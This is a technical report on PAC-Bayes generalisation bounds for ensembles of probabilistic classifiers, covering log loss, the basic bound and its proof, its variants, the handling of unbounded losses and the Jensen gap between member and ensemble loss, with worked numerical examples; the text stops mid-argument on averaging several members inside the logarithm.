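# PAC-Bayes generalisation bounds for ensembles: guarantees on test log-likelihood, the role of diversity, and looseness in practice

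## Ensembles, log-likelihood and generalisation bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds are results in statistical learning theory that limit, with high probability, how badly a weighted mixture of predictors will do on new data, given how well it did on the data at hand. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", a term that goes back to Leslie Valiant's 1984 work on guarantees that hold up to a small error and a small chance of failure. "Bayes" refers to the prior and posterior distributions over predictors that appear in every such bound. An ensemble, which combines the predictions of several models into one, is a mixture of this kind. The bounds might therefore guarantee an ensemble's performance before testing, and might help to explain why ensembles often predict better than their members. Whether they do either depends a good deal on how one combines the predictions and scores the result.

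### Probabilistic classifiers and deep ensembles

A probabilistic classifier takes an input x and returns a probability for each possible label y. For example, x might be the morning's air pressure and cloud cover, and the output might be 0.9 for rain and 0.1 for dry. In a neural network, the weights θ determine these probabilities, and p(y | x, θ) denotes the probability the network gives to label y for input x.

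A deep ensemble consists of several neural networks with the same architecture that differ only through the randomness of their training. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) gave the usual recipe in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. They train each network, five by default, on the whole training set from its own random weights and in its own random order, then average the networks' probabilities with equal weight. Older ensemble methods make the members differ by training each one on a random resample of the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that resampling hurt their deep networks, probably because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and that random starts and random ordering gave enough variety without it.

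Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, still rank deep ensembles as the de facto gold standard for estimating the uncertainty of a network's predictions. Five members remain the common choice. Adding more brings diminishing returns, while the compute for training and the storage grow in proportion to the number of members. According to the survey, the advantage of ensembles narrows once the single networks are well calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence matches how often they are right.

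### Log loss

Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigned to the true label. If it rains, a forecast that gave rain a probability of 0.9 has a log loss of 0.105 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), a forecast of 0.5 has a loss of 0.693, and a forecast of 0.01 has a loss of 4.605. Guessing uniformly among ten labels gives a loss of ln 10, or 2.303, whatever the true label is. The average log loss over a test set is the negative test log-likelihood, so a higher test log-likelihood means a lower average log loss. Log loss has no upper limit, but the simplest generalisation bounds assume a loss between 0 and some constant C.

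Forecasters with the same error rate can have different log losses. Suppose it rains on 70% of mornings with certain conditions. A forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.7 on all of them has an expected log loss of 0.611, and one who gives it 0.9 has 0.765. Both predict rain every time, so they have the same error rate. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, which means that no forecast has a better expected score than the true probabilities. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend training with a proper scoring rule, and log loss was one of their test metrics.

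Suppose an ensemble has two members, and on a day when it rains the first gave rain a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.3. Their log losses are 0.105 and 1.204, which average 0.655. The ensemble forecasts the average probability, 0.6, and its loss is 0.511. This is worse than the better member's loss but better than the members' average loss. Under log loss, the ensemble can never do worse than its members' average loss, and the difference, here 0.144, is the Jensen gap.

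### Three ways to use a set of predictors

Let ρ be a set of weights, one per ensemble member, that add up to one. In a deep ensemble of five, each member has weight 1/5. There are three common ways to turn ρ into predictions, and papers on guarantees switch between them, sometimes without making the change clear.

The simplest prediction rule to analyse draws one ensemble member at random, with probabilities ρ, for each new input and uses its prediction. This is known as a Gibbs classifier or randomised predictor. Its expected loss is the ρ-weighted mean of the members' losses, called the average member loss.

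One can instead average the members' probabilities, as deep ensembles do. In this report, "ensemble" always means a predictor that does this.

Alternatively, the members can vote. Each member votes for the label to which it assigns the highest probability, and the ensemble predicts the label with the largest total weight. This gives a label without a probability, so we can measure the vote's error rate but not its log loss.

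Adding a third member that gave rain a probability of 0.4 on the rainy day shows that averaging, voting and drawing a member at random can give different results. The average probability of rain is now 0.533, so the ensemble correctly predicts rain. The vote wrongly favours dry by two to one, and a member drawn at random is right one time in three. Older papers sometimes use "averaging" for what is really a vote. For instance, the "model averaging" in McAllester (2003), *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, picks the label that a weighted majority of models favours.

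Averaging or voting over an ensemble's members can improve predictions because their mistakes cancel, whereas predicting with one randomly drawn member gains nothing from the others. If five classifiers each err on 30% of inputs, and err independently, a majority of them is wrong on about 16%. Hauptvogel and Igel (2024), in *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles*, give a general formula for this effect, under which the vote's error approaches zero as members are added. They call the independence assumption idealised and not realistic. Networks trained on the same data tend to make mistakes on the same examples, and the term "diversity" is meant to describe how much they differ.

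### What "with probability at least 1 − δ" refers to

Suppose the data are n input-label pairs. The empirical loss L̂(θ) of a predictor θ is its mean loss on those pairs, which is its training loss if it learned from them. The population loss L(θ) is its expected loss on a new pair from the same distribution. We can't compute L(θ) exactly because we don't know that distribution. A generalisation bound is an upper limit on L(θ) in terms of L̂(θ) and a few other quantities. For an ensemble with weights ρ, the bound is on L(ρ), the population log loss of the averaged prediction.

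The standard bounds assume that the pairs are i.i.d. (independent draws from one fixed distribution). Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, points out that the whole theory depends on this assumption, and that it is the only one that cannot be verified. His example is weather prediction, where independence is at best a fair approximation for days that are far apart.

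For a single predictor that someone fixed before seeing the data, the theory is short. L̂(θ) is then an average of n independent terms whose expected value is L(θ), and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on such averages, gives

L(θ) ≤ L̂(θ) + C √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ), with probability at least 1 − δ.

The probability here is over the draw of the n examples. If a thousand research groups each collected their own sample and computed this limit with δ = 0.05, on average at most fifty of their statements would be false. Each group's statement is either true or false, and the group cannot tell which. The statement bounds L(θ), which is an expectation over future examples, so it does not guarantee anything about the next hundred test examples. In Langford's example, a rule that always predicts "not rain" errs on 38 of 100 days. With δ = 0.1, the two-sided version of the formula puts its true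 error rate between 0.26 and 0.50.

This argument fails for training data because a learning algorithm picks θ for its low L̂(θ), so the empirical loss of the chosen predictor tends to understate its true loss. The usual fix is a bound that holds for all candidates at once. Before seeing the data, one divides the permitted failure probability δ among the candidates, and those with smaller shares get looser bounds. In Langford's rain example, if the 100 days had been training data and he had set aside a tenth of δ for the "not rain" rule beforehand, the interval would widen to between 0.22 and 0.54.

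PAC-Bayes bounds extend this to mixtures. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives a version in which, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, the inequality holds for every ρ simultaneously. The guarantee therefore still holds if ρ is chosen after looking at the data, even by minimising the bound itself.

### Prior, posterior and KL divergence

The prior π is the division of δ among candidates, chosen in advance. More generally, π is any probability distribution over predictors that does not depend on the data used to compute the bound. The posterior ρ is a distribution over predictors that may depend on those data in any way. Both names come from Bayesian statistics, where a prior expresses beliefs and Bayes' rule turns it into the posterior. According to *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024), McAllester noticed the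 resemblance and the terms remained in use. The resemblance is loose because, as *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (2020) explains, the prior is an analytical device that the learning algorithm may ignore, and the posterior need not come from Bayesian inference. Langford even puts "prior" in quotation marks.

A bad prior makes a bound loose but never false. The distance between the two distributions determines the damage, and the usual measure of it is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a finite set of predictors,

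KL(ρ‖π) = Σ ρ(θ) ln( ρ(θ) / π(θ) ).

With four predictors and a prior π that gives each of them 1/4, the divergence is zero if ρ equals π. If ρ puts 1/2 on each of two predictors, it is ½ ln 2 + ½ ln 2 = ln 2, or 0.693. If ρ puts everything on one predictor, it is ln 4, or 1.386. In general, when ρ puts everything on a single predictor θ, the divergence is ln(1/π(θ)), so it is larger for predictors with lower prior probability.

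The divergence is infinite if ρ puts weight where π has none, which is a problem for deep ensembles. A typical prior is continuous over a network's real-valued weights, so any particular setting has prior probability zero. Five trained networks, treated as five exact points, therefore have infinite divergence from the prior. Langford, Seeger and Megiddo noticed this early on, in *An Improved Predictive Accuracy Bound for Averaging Classifiers*, but did not think it a serious problem in practice. Small shifts in the parameters usually change the predictions very little, so one can replace each point with a narrow distribution around it.

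### Vacuous bounds and certificates

A certificate is a bound whose terms can all be computed, so it gives a number for a trained predictor. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, contrasts such bounds with oracle bounds, which compare a predictor with the best one available and contain unobservable quantities. Oracle bounds are useful for theory and for judging whether more data would help, but they give no numerical guarantee for a particular model.

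Alquier applies the same bound to two examples. For M candidate classifiers, a uniform prior, and a loss that counts errors, the bound is the best empirical error plus √( ln(M/δ) / (2n) ). With 100 classifiers, 1,000 examples, a best empirical error of 0.26 and δ = 0.05, the guaranteed error rate is 0.322, which is usable. The second example is a small neural network with 100 hidden units that sorts images of 100 by 100 pixels into two classes. Each weight is either +1 or −1, so there are 2 to the power 1,000,100 possible networks. If one of them fits 10,000 training images perfectly, Alquier prints a bound of 13.58 on its error rate, though the formula gives about 5.9. Both bounds are useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

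Such a bound is vacuous, meaning that it guarantees nothing beyond what was known before training. With a hundred times as many images, the formula would give 0.59, which is still worse than random guessing between two classes. For log loss the baseline is uniform guessing, so with ten labels a bound above ln 10 ≈ 2.303 is vacuous.

### Origins

Shawe-Taylor and Williamson took the first step towards PAC-Bayes bounds in 1997 with a PAC analysis of a Bayesian estimator. McAllester (1998), in *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems*, proved the first bounds to carry the name, for countable sets of predictors. McAllester (1999), in *PAC-Bayesian Model Averaging*, extended them to arbitrary sets, including those with real-valued parameters. He wanted to keep the Bayesian freedom to build knowledge of the problem into a prior, without assuming that the prior is right. Langford and Seeger tightened the bound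 in 2001, and Seeger (2002), in *PAC-Bayesian Generalisation Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification*, gave a much simpler proof.

PAC-Bayes theory was applied to ensembles early on, because older theory suggested that combining predictors was a mistake, even though it worked well in practice. Bounds of the Occam's razor type penalise a predictor by the length of its description, and a combination of many predictors takes longer to describe than one. Langford and colleagues used the PAC-Bayes theorem to derive a bound on the error of a weighted vote that improves as the vote spreads over more predictors, provided the vote still wins by a clear margin on most training examples. The bound improves because spreading the weight reduces the KL divergence from the prior. With a uniform prior over 10,000 predictors, choosing one of them gives a KL divergence of ln 10,000, or 9.2, while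 spreading the weight evenly over half of them gives only ln 2, or 0.7.

They illustrated the point with a toy problem of 10,000 equally good predictors and between 10 and 150 examples, where equal weights were the right answer. With few examples, AdaBoost, a popular algorithm that builds a weighted vote step by step, put all its weight on a single lucky predictor. A method that weighted each predictor smoothly according to its training error kept the divergence low throughout. The problem was designed to favour spreading the weight, but it does show that the bound and the older theory lead to opposite recommendations.

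The basic theorem concerns a model drawn at random from ρ, while practitioners average the models' predictions or take a vote. McAllester wrote in 2003 that averaging should intuitively do better than drawing at random, but that proving a better guarantee for it remained an open problem. The same mismatch arose in deep learning. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) credits Dziugaite and Roy (2017) and Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2021) with making PAC-Bayes popular there, and both papers studied stochastic neural networks, which draw their weights at random from ρ.

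## The basic PAC-Bayes bound and its proof

The theorem behind most PAC-Bayes results limits the average member loss. Write E_ρ for a mean over members weighted by ρ, E_π for a mean weighted by the prior, and E_S for a mean over all the samples of n examples that one might have drawn. Choose the prior π, the confidence level 1 − δ and a positive number λ before seeing the data. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, every posterior ρ satisfies

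E_ρ[L(θ)] ≤ E_ρ[L̂(θ)] + ( KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) + ψ ) / λ,

where ψ = ln E_π E_S exp( λ (L(θ) − L̂(θ)) ).

*PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* (Germain, Bach and colleagues, 2016) uses this version of the bound, which comes from work by Alquier, Ridgway and Chopin. The moment term ψ measures how far empirical losses can fall below population losses for members drawn from the prior. It is the only quantity on the right-hand side that depends on the unknown data distribution. A larger λ shrinks the KL and confidence terms but increases ψ. The bound is first-order because each member's loss enters separately, so it does not capture how members' errors are related.

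### The proof

The first step is a change of measure, which replaces an average under ρ with an average under π. For any function h(θ), define a reweighted prior π_h(θ) = π(θ) e^h(θ) / E_π[e^h]. Writing out the definition of the KL divergence gives

KL(ρ‖π_h) = KL(ρ‖π) − E_ρ[h] + ln E_π[e^h].

A KL divergence is never negative, so E_ρ[h] ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + ln E_π[e^h]. Alquier traces this inequality to Kullback for finite sets and to Donsker and Varadhan in general. Setting h = λ(L − L̂) and writing Z for E_π[e^h] gives λ E_ρ[L − L̂] ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + ln Z, which holds for every sample and every ρ. Since Z does not depend on ρ, an upper bound on Z gives a bound for all posteriors at once.

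Z depends on the sample, but Markov's inequality bounds it with high probability. A non-negative random variable exceeds 1/δ times its expected value with probability at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ, ln Z ≤ ln E_S[Z] + ln(1/δ).

We still need to evaluate E_S[Z], which is an average over samples of an average over members. Exchanging the two expectations gives E_π E_S exp(λ(L − L̂)), whose logarithm is ψ. Dividing by λ gives the theorem. The exchange helps because the inner average is now over samples with θ fixed, which is the simple case from the previous section.

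This last step is the only one that uses the prior's independence from the data. If π changed with the sample, one could not move E_π outside E_S. Suppose that 1,024 predictors guess yes-or-no labels by independent coin flips, so each has a true error rate of 0.5. The chance that at least one of them labels all ten training examples correctly is 63%. Placing both the prior and the posterior entirely on that predictor would make the KL divergence zero, and at δ = 0.05 the formula for bounded losses below would put its error rate under 0.39. This bound would be false for about 63% of samples instead of at most 5%. With a uniform prior fixed beforehand, the KL divergence is ln 1,024 = 6.9 and the bound is 0.70, which is true but too loose to be useful.

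For a loss between 0 and C, a lemma of Hoeffding's gives E_S exp(λ(L − L̂)) ≤ exp(λ²C²/(8n)) for each fixed member. Hence ψ ≤ λ²C²/(8n), and the bound becomes

E_ρ[L(θ)] ≤ E_ρ[L̂(θ)] + ( KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) ) / λ + λC²/(8n).

Every term is now computable. This form goes back to a preprint by Olivier Catoni. If ρ puts all its weight on one of M predictors and the prior is uniform, the KL divergence is ln M, and the best λ reproduces the bound for M candidates from the previous section. Van Erven (2014), in *PAC-Bayes Mini-tutorial*, therefore describes the main innovation as a continuous version of the union bound, which divides δ among candidates. Catoni disagreed with critics who thought the method offered nothing more, arguing that union bounds alone could hardly give his sharper "local" results, which use a prior concentrated on good predictors.

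Small changes to the proof give other bounds. Using Jensen's inequality in place of Markov's removes the ln(1/δ) term, but the bound then holds only on average over samples. Another version bounds the loss of a single member drawn from ρ and replaces the KL divergence with the logarithm of ρ(θ)/π(θ) for that member.

### Two predictors and 500 examples

*How Good Is PAC-Bayes at Explaining Generalisation?* (Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues, 2025) works through an example small enough to check by hand. There are two predictors, n = 500, and the loss lies between 0 and 1. On the sample, one predictor makes no errors and the other is wrong half the time. The prior gives each predictor weight 1/2, and δ = 0.05. The paper sets λ = 0.01, but its λ multiplies the KL term, so this corresponds to λ = 100 here.

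For a given λ, the Gibbs posterior minimises the bound. It weights each member in proportion to π(θ) exp(−λL̂(θ)). With log loss and λ = n, it is the ordinary Bayesian posterior. In this example the imperfect predictor's weight is multiplied by e⁻⁵⁰, so ρ puts almost all its weight on the perfect one and the KL divergence is about ln 2.

| Term | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Average empirical loss | practically zero | 0.0000 |
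| KL term | ln 2 / 100 | 0.0069 |
| Confidence term | ln 20 / 100 | 0.0300 |
| Moment term | 100 / (8 × 500) | 0.0250 |
| Bound | sum | 0.062 |

Using the data to choose between the two predictors accounts for only 0.007 of the 0.062, because the same formula would have given 0.055 if we had fixed the perfect predictor in advance.

Picard-Weibel and colleagues compare this with a prior that puts all its weight on a single predictor with an empirical loss of 0.1. The posterior cannot put weight on any other predictor, because the KL divergence would be infinite. The bound is therefore 0.1 + 0.030 + 0.025 = 0.155. Yet the average empirical loss is 0.1 under this prior and 0.25 under the uniform one. A good bound depends on the prior giving reasonable weight to some good predictor, a condition they make precise in a general theorem.

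### Choosing λ

If the KL divergence were known in advance, the best choice would be λ = √( 8n (KL + ln(1/δ)) ) / C, which makes the two penalties sum to C √( (KL + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ). In the example above, this would give λ ≈ 121 and a bound of 0.061. But the KL divergence depends on ρ, and therefore on the data, while the theorem requires λ to be fixed before seeing the data.

The usual remedy is to fix a grid of λ values in advance, prove the bound for all of them at once, and use the best. With k values, ln(1/δ) becomes ln(k/δ). For n = 50,000, taking every whole number from 1 to n adds 10.8 to the numerator. A grid of powers of e, which Langford and Caruana used early on, has only 11 values and adds 2.4. If the best λ lies inside the grid's range, using the nearest grid value raises the penalty by at most 13%. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) uses a similar argument to optimise λ for a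 wider class of losses, which adds a term of ln n or ln ln n.

Some authors fix λ as a function of n. Germain and colleagues point out that with λ = n the bound never converges to the empirical loss, because λC²/(8n) stays at C²/8 (C²/2 with their looser constant) however large n is. With λ = √n, all the penalties vanish as n grows if the KL divergence stays fixed. *Improved PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Linear Regression* (2019) notes the same lack of convergence at λ = n, but describes that choice as interesting because of its link to Bayesian inference.

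Whether the bound converges as n grows is a poor guide to choosing λ at a fixed sample size, though. With C = 1, n = 10,000 and a KL divergence of 1,000, the penalty without the confidence term is 0.225 for λ = n and 10.0 for λ = √n. The best possible λ gives 0.224. Posteriors far from the prior need a λ of the order of n.

### The forms of McAllester, Maurer and Catoni

The three steps of the proof work for any function F of the member and the sample, not only for λ(L − L̂). Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil (2026), in *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime*, state the general version, which first appeared in this form in a 2020 paper by Rivasplata and colleagues. With probability at least 1 − δ,

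E_ρ[F] ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + ln( E_S E_π[e^F] / δ ).

Different choices of F give the well-known bounds for losses between 0 and 1.

McAllester's bound of 1999 has no λ to choose. It adds to the average empirical loss the quantity

√( (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) + (5/2) ln n + 8) / (2n − 1) ).

Langford and Seeger's improvement, in the slightly sharper version that Andreas Maurer proved, measures the gap between empirical and population loss differently. Let kl(q|p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)), the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities q and p. Taking F = n·kl(L̂|L) gives

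kl( E_ρ[L̂] | E_ρ[L] ) ≤ ( KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n.

The upper bound on the average member loss is the largest p for which kl(E_ρ[L̂]|p) is at most the right-hand side, which a computer can find in a few steps. Applying Pinsker's inequality, kl(q|p) ≥ 2(p − q)², gives a square-root bound like McAllester's with better constants, so the kl form is always at least as tight as this square-root bound.

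Catoni's later bound keeps λ but chooses F so that the moment term disappears. With a = λ/n, it reads

E_ρ[L] ≤ ( 1 − exp( −a E_ρ[L̂] − (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/n ) ) / ( 1 − e⁻ᵃ ).

Its F has an exponential moment of at most 1, so the bound contains neither ψ nor ln(2√n). At the same λ, it is never looser than the linear bound from the proof above.

The table applies these formulas to a posterior that puts all its mass on one of two predictors, for three values of that predictor's empirical loss, again with n = 500 and δ = 0.05.

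| Bound | Empirical loss 0 | Empirical loss 0.1 | Empirical loss 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, λ = 100 | 0.062 | 0.162 | 0.562 |
| McAllester (1999) | 0.165 | 0.265 | 0.665 |
| Square root, from Maurer and Pinsker | 0.087 | 0.187 | 0.587 |
| Maurer, binary kl | 0.015 | 0.160 | 0.586 |
| Catoni, λ = 100 | 0.041 | 0.149 | 0.562 |
| Catoni, λ = 500 | 0.012 | 0.161 | 0.630 |

Near an empirical loss of one half, the square-root and kl forms agree to within 0.001, so the simpler square-root form is adequate. When the training loss is close to zero, the kl form is several times tighter. Catoni's bound can be tighter still, but only if λ suits the eventual training loss, so one has to guess λ or use a grid of values, which loosens the bound. Alquier reports a study of other choices of F, and it seems that none beats the kl form on average, apart from the ln(2√n) term.

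The advantage at low training loss is a difference in rates. Tolstikhin and Seldin's explicit version of the kl bound, with B = KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ), is

E_ρ[L] ≤ E_ρ[L̂] + √( 2 E_ρ[L̂] B / n ) + 2B/n.

If the empirical loss is zero, only the 2B/n term remains. For a fixed KL divergence, a hundred times as many examples then shrink the penalty about a hundredfold instead of tenfold. This matters for deep networks, which often fit their training data perfectly. Rates of 1/n are also possible without a perfect fit. Wang and Yang (2026) explain in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* that a sufficient condition is for the variance of a predictor's excess loss over the best predictor to be at most a constant times the mean of that excess loss.

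Maurer and colleagues also found a way to compute the KL term for a Gibbs posterior. They plot the posterior's mean training loss as λ rises from zero, and the KL divergence is the area between this curve and its final height. In the example with two predictors, the mean loss starts at 1/4 and falls to zero, and the area under it is exactly ln 2. If the labels are random, a large network can still reach zero training loss, but the curve falls slowly, so the area is large and the bound stays weak. Nobody can sample exactly from the Gibbs posterior of a real network. The bounds Maurer and colleagues report for image classifiers rely on an approximate sampler and a heuristic calibration step, so they predict the test error closely but do not strictly guarantee it.

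### Why log loss breaks the assumption

All these explicit forms need a finite C, which log loss does not have, so Hoeffding's lemma gives no limit on ψ at all.

Any proof would face this difficulty. A weather model might give hail a probability of zero in a place where hail falls on one morning in a million. Its population log loss is then infinite. Yet a sample of 10,000 mornings contains no hail with probability 0.99, and the model's empirical loss on such a sample may be low. No finite correction computed from those mornings could give a valid bound. The options are to assume something about the rare bad cases, give up on a computable bound, or change the predictor.

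### Assuming light tails

The closest substitute for boundedness is to assume that each member's loss is sub-Gaussian, meaning that its exponential moments are no larger than those of a normal variable with some variance s². Then ψ ≤ λ²s²/(2n), and the bound keeps the same form. A weaker assumption allows sub-gamma losses, whose large values become rare only at an exponential rate. It adds a second constant c and gives ψ ≤ λ²s²/(2n(1 − cλ/n)) for λ below n/c.

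Germain and colleagues proved the sub-gamma version at λ = n to cover Bayesian linear regression. They derived formulas for s² and c for squared loss with normally distributed inputs, noise and prior. The formulas require the noise level and the length of the true weight vector, which are unknown in practice, and s² grows with the number of inputs. With 100 inputs of variance 1, a prior variance of 0.01 per weight, a true weight vector of length 1 and a noise variance of 0.1, the formulas add a constant of 2.14 to the training loss, whatever the sample size. The best predictor's expected loss in this case is only 0.1.

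A classifier's log loss cannot be negative. This helps because the moment term can be large only if the empirical loss falls below the population loss on some samples, and a non-negative loss can fall no further than zero. *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* uses the inequality e⁻ˣ ≤ 1 − x + x²/2 for x ≥ 0 to show that ψ ≤ λ²M/(2n), where M is the largest expected squared loss of any member, so it is enough for M to be finite. For neural networks, however, M is infinite, because it is taken over every possible setting of the weights, and scaling up the last layer of a network that makes mistakes raises its loss without limit.

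*A note on generalization bounds for losses with finite moments* (2024) and *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* survey many results of this kind, ordered by how heavy a tail they permit. Weaker assumptions can make the bound much looser. Alquier gives a bound that assumes only that each member's loss has variance at most κ. Its penalty is √( κ(1 + χ²) / (nδ) ), where χ² is the chi-square divergence, another measure of the distance from ρ to π. If the prior weights 10,000 predictors equally and the posterior puts all its weight on one, 1 + χ² equals 10,000, while the KL divergence is 9.2. The penalty also depends on 1/δ rather than its logarithm. With 10,000 examples, κ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the penalty for this posterior is 4.5.

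Recent work tries to tie the tail constant to the prior, so that it need not cover the worst member imaginable. *Improving Generalization of Complex Models under Unbounded Loss Using PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2023) does this for networks with a normal prior centred on their random starting weights. Near the best settings of the prior's width, its constant is much smaller than those of earlier bounds. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, let each member have its own limit a(θ) on the size of its outputs. If the loss changes by at most ℓ times the change in the outputs, then

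ψ ≤ ln E_π exp( λ²ℓ²a(θ)²/(2n) ),

and this contains only the prior and known constants. Log loss qualifies when the outputs are the scores that a classifier converts into probabilities. With a normal prior, they show that this term grows with the square root of the dimension, which improves on a 2020 result by Haddouche and colleagues. Their aim is a guarantee for the single network at the centre of ρ, which is not an ensemble.

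For Gibbs posteriors, Wang and Yang instead assume that loss differences have sub-exponential tails, a condition close to sub-gamma, and merge the empirical loss and the KL term into one integral over the parameters. In classical models this integral yields a penalty that grows like (d/2) ln n for d parameters. For overparameterised models they replace d/2 with a coefficient that excludes directions in which changing the weights leaves the loss unchanged. This coefficient can be much smaller than d/2, but computing it typically requires algebraic geometry.

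### Leaving ψ unknown

Masegosa (2019), in *Learning under Model Misspecification*, uses the general bound for log loss with λ = cn, where c is a constant, and does not try to evaluate ψ. He argues that the known ways of bounding ψ need strong assumptions and would work only for very simple models. Since ψ does not depend on ρ, minimising the remaining terms still gives the posterior that minimises the bound. The bound can therefore serve as a training objective but not as a certificate, because its value at the minimum is unknown.

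The missing ψ term may be large, because ψ is the logarithm of a mean of exponentials, which a few bad members can dominate. If λ = n = 1,000 and the members' losses fluctuate like normal variables with variance 1, then ψ/λ is 0.5. If one in a thousand members, by prior weight, has variance 4 instead, ψ/λ rises to 1.99. Two priors with equal KL terms can therefore have very different values of ψ, so comparing them without ψ can be misleading.

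### Capping the loss

The remaining option is to change the predictor so that its log loss cannot exceed a known limit. Mixing each prediction with a uniform guess does this by replacing each predicted probability p with (1 − ε)p + ε/K, where K is the number of labels and ε is a small number chosen in advance. With ten classes and ε = 0.01, every label receives a probability of at least 0.001, so the loss cannot exceed ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats, and the bounded-loss theorems apply after dividing the loss by ln 1,000.

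Mixing raises the loss on any example by at most −ln(0.99), or about 0.01 nats. For example, a probability of 0.9 for the true label becomes 0.892, and the loss rises from 0.105 to 0.114. On examples where the original network was confidently wrong, mixing lowers the loss, sometimes greatly. The guarantee covers only the capped predictor. The uncapped one could have a far higher log loss, as the hail example shows, so one should deploy the capped version.

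Capping suits ensembles because mixing is linear, so capping each member's probabilities and then averaging them gives the same result as averaging first and then capping.

The penalty is proportional to the cap C. With n = 50,000 and a KL divergence of 1,000, the square-root penalty is about 0.10 for an error rate but 0.69 nats for the capped log loss. Once the KL divergence reaches about 11,000, the penalty alone equals the loss of uniform guessing, which is a third of the cap. Lowering ε to 0.0001 would make the distortion negligible but raise the cap to 11.5 nats. Raising ε to 0.1 would lower the cap to 4.6 nats but add up to 0.105 nats to the loss on every example.

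## From the average member's loss to the ensemble's loss

The bounds in the previous section limit the average member loss, E_ρ[L(θ)], whereas the loss of a deep ensemble is L(ρ). Jensen's inequality connects the two quantities. The logarithm is a concave function, so the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. For every example (x, y), therefore,

−ln E_ρ[p(y | x, θ)] ≤ E_ρ[−ln p(y | x, θ)].

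Averaging over new examples gives L(ρ) ≤ E_ρ[L(θ)]. Any upper bound on the average member's loss therefore also bounds the ensemble's log loss, at the same confidence level and with no new assumptions.

### The Jensen gap

The difference between the two sides of the inequality is the Jensen gap, which gives the identity

ensemble loss = average member loss − Jensen gap.

Suppose two members with equal weight assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 to the true label. Their losses are 0.105 and 0.693 nats, which average 0.399. The ensemble assigns the label a probability of 0.7, so its loss is 0.357. The Jensen gap, computed from the unrounded losses, is 0.043.

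With equal weights, the gap is the logarithm of the ratio between the arithmetic and geometric means of the members' probabilities. Only the ratios between the members' probabilities matter, so 0.09 and 0.05 would give the same gap of 0.043, although both members would predict badly. The gap is large when a few members give the true label almost no probability. If four members give it 0.9 and a fifth gives it 0.001, the average member loss is 1.466, the ensemble loss is 0.328 and the gap is 1.138. On any single example, an equally weighted ensemble of M members cannot have a lower loss than its best member, and its loss is at most ln M higher.

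The gap can be large for real networks. Sommer, Schulte and colleagues (2026), in *Towards E-Value Based Stopping Rules for Bayesian Deep Ensembles*, trained 16 vision transformers, each with 22 million parameters, on Imagenette, a ten-class image dataset. The networks' mean test log loss was 1.611 and their ensemble's was 0.905, so the Jensen gap was 0.71 nats. A valid first-order bound cannot be lower than the average member loss, so even the tightest possible one would be about 1.61 here, which is slightly nearer to the loss from uniform guessing (2.303) than to the ensemble's actual loss.

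"Test log-likelihood" can also mean something else for a mixture. The note *Evaluating model ensembles* distinguishes three scores by when they average over the members. The average member loss takes the logarithm first and then averages. The ensemble loss averages the members' probabilities for each example before taking the logarithm. The joint score, used in a fully Bayesian evaluation, multiplies each member's probabilities over the whole test set, then averages over members before taking the logarithm. Suppose it rains on two mornings, and one member gave rain 0.9 and then 0.5 while the other gave it 0.5 and then 0.9. The ensemble loss is 0.357 per morning. Both members gave the two mornings together a probability of 0.45, so the joint score is 0.399 per morning, the same as the average member loss. Deep ensembles are normally scored example by example, and L(ρ) always refers to the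 ensemble loss here.

### What the first-order bound leaves out

The first-order bound does not account for how the members' errors are related, so it is loose for an ensemble and can also be lower for a ρ whose ensemble has a higher loss. Suppose both members in the first example gave the true label probability 0.68, instead of 0.9 and 0.5. The average member loss would fall from 0.399 to 0.386, but the ensemble loss would rise from 0.357 to 0.386, because averaging two identical predictions changes nothing.

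More data does not solve the problem. Suppose it rains on 60% of mornings, and one forecaster always gives rain a probability of 0.9 while another always gives 0.3. Their expected losses are 0.984 and 0.865. The average member loss is linear in the weights, so putting all the weight on the second forecaster minimises it. Equal weights would give a forecast of 0.6, which is exactly right, and a loss of 0.673. The Bayesian posterior minimises the members' individual losses plus a KL penalty, which is the starting point of *Predictively Oriented Gaussian Process Posteriors* (2026). After 1,000 mornings, the posterior would almost always put practically all its weight on the second forecaster.

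Neither forecaster matches the true distribution, so the model is misspecified. If one did, no mixture could have a lower expected log loss, and it would be right to concentrate the weight on that forecaster.

### Averaging several members inside the logarithm

One remedy is to subtract a variance from the bound, as Masegosa did. Another is to move some of the averaging inside the logarithm. Morningstar, Alemi and Dillon (2022), in *PAC^m-Bayes*, draw m members independently from ρ and average their probabilities before taking the logarithm. The expected loss of such a group is

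L_m(ρ) = E[ −ln( (1/m) Σ_j p(y | x, θ_j) ) ],

where the expectation is over both the new example and the m draws. With one draw, this is the average member loss. As m grows, the group's average approaches the full mixture, and L_m(ρ) approaches the ensemble loss.

The loss can only fall as m increases:

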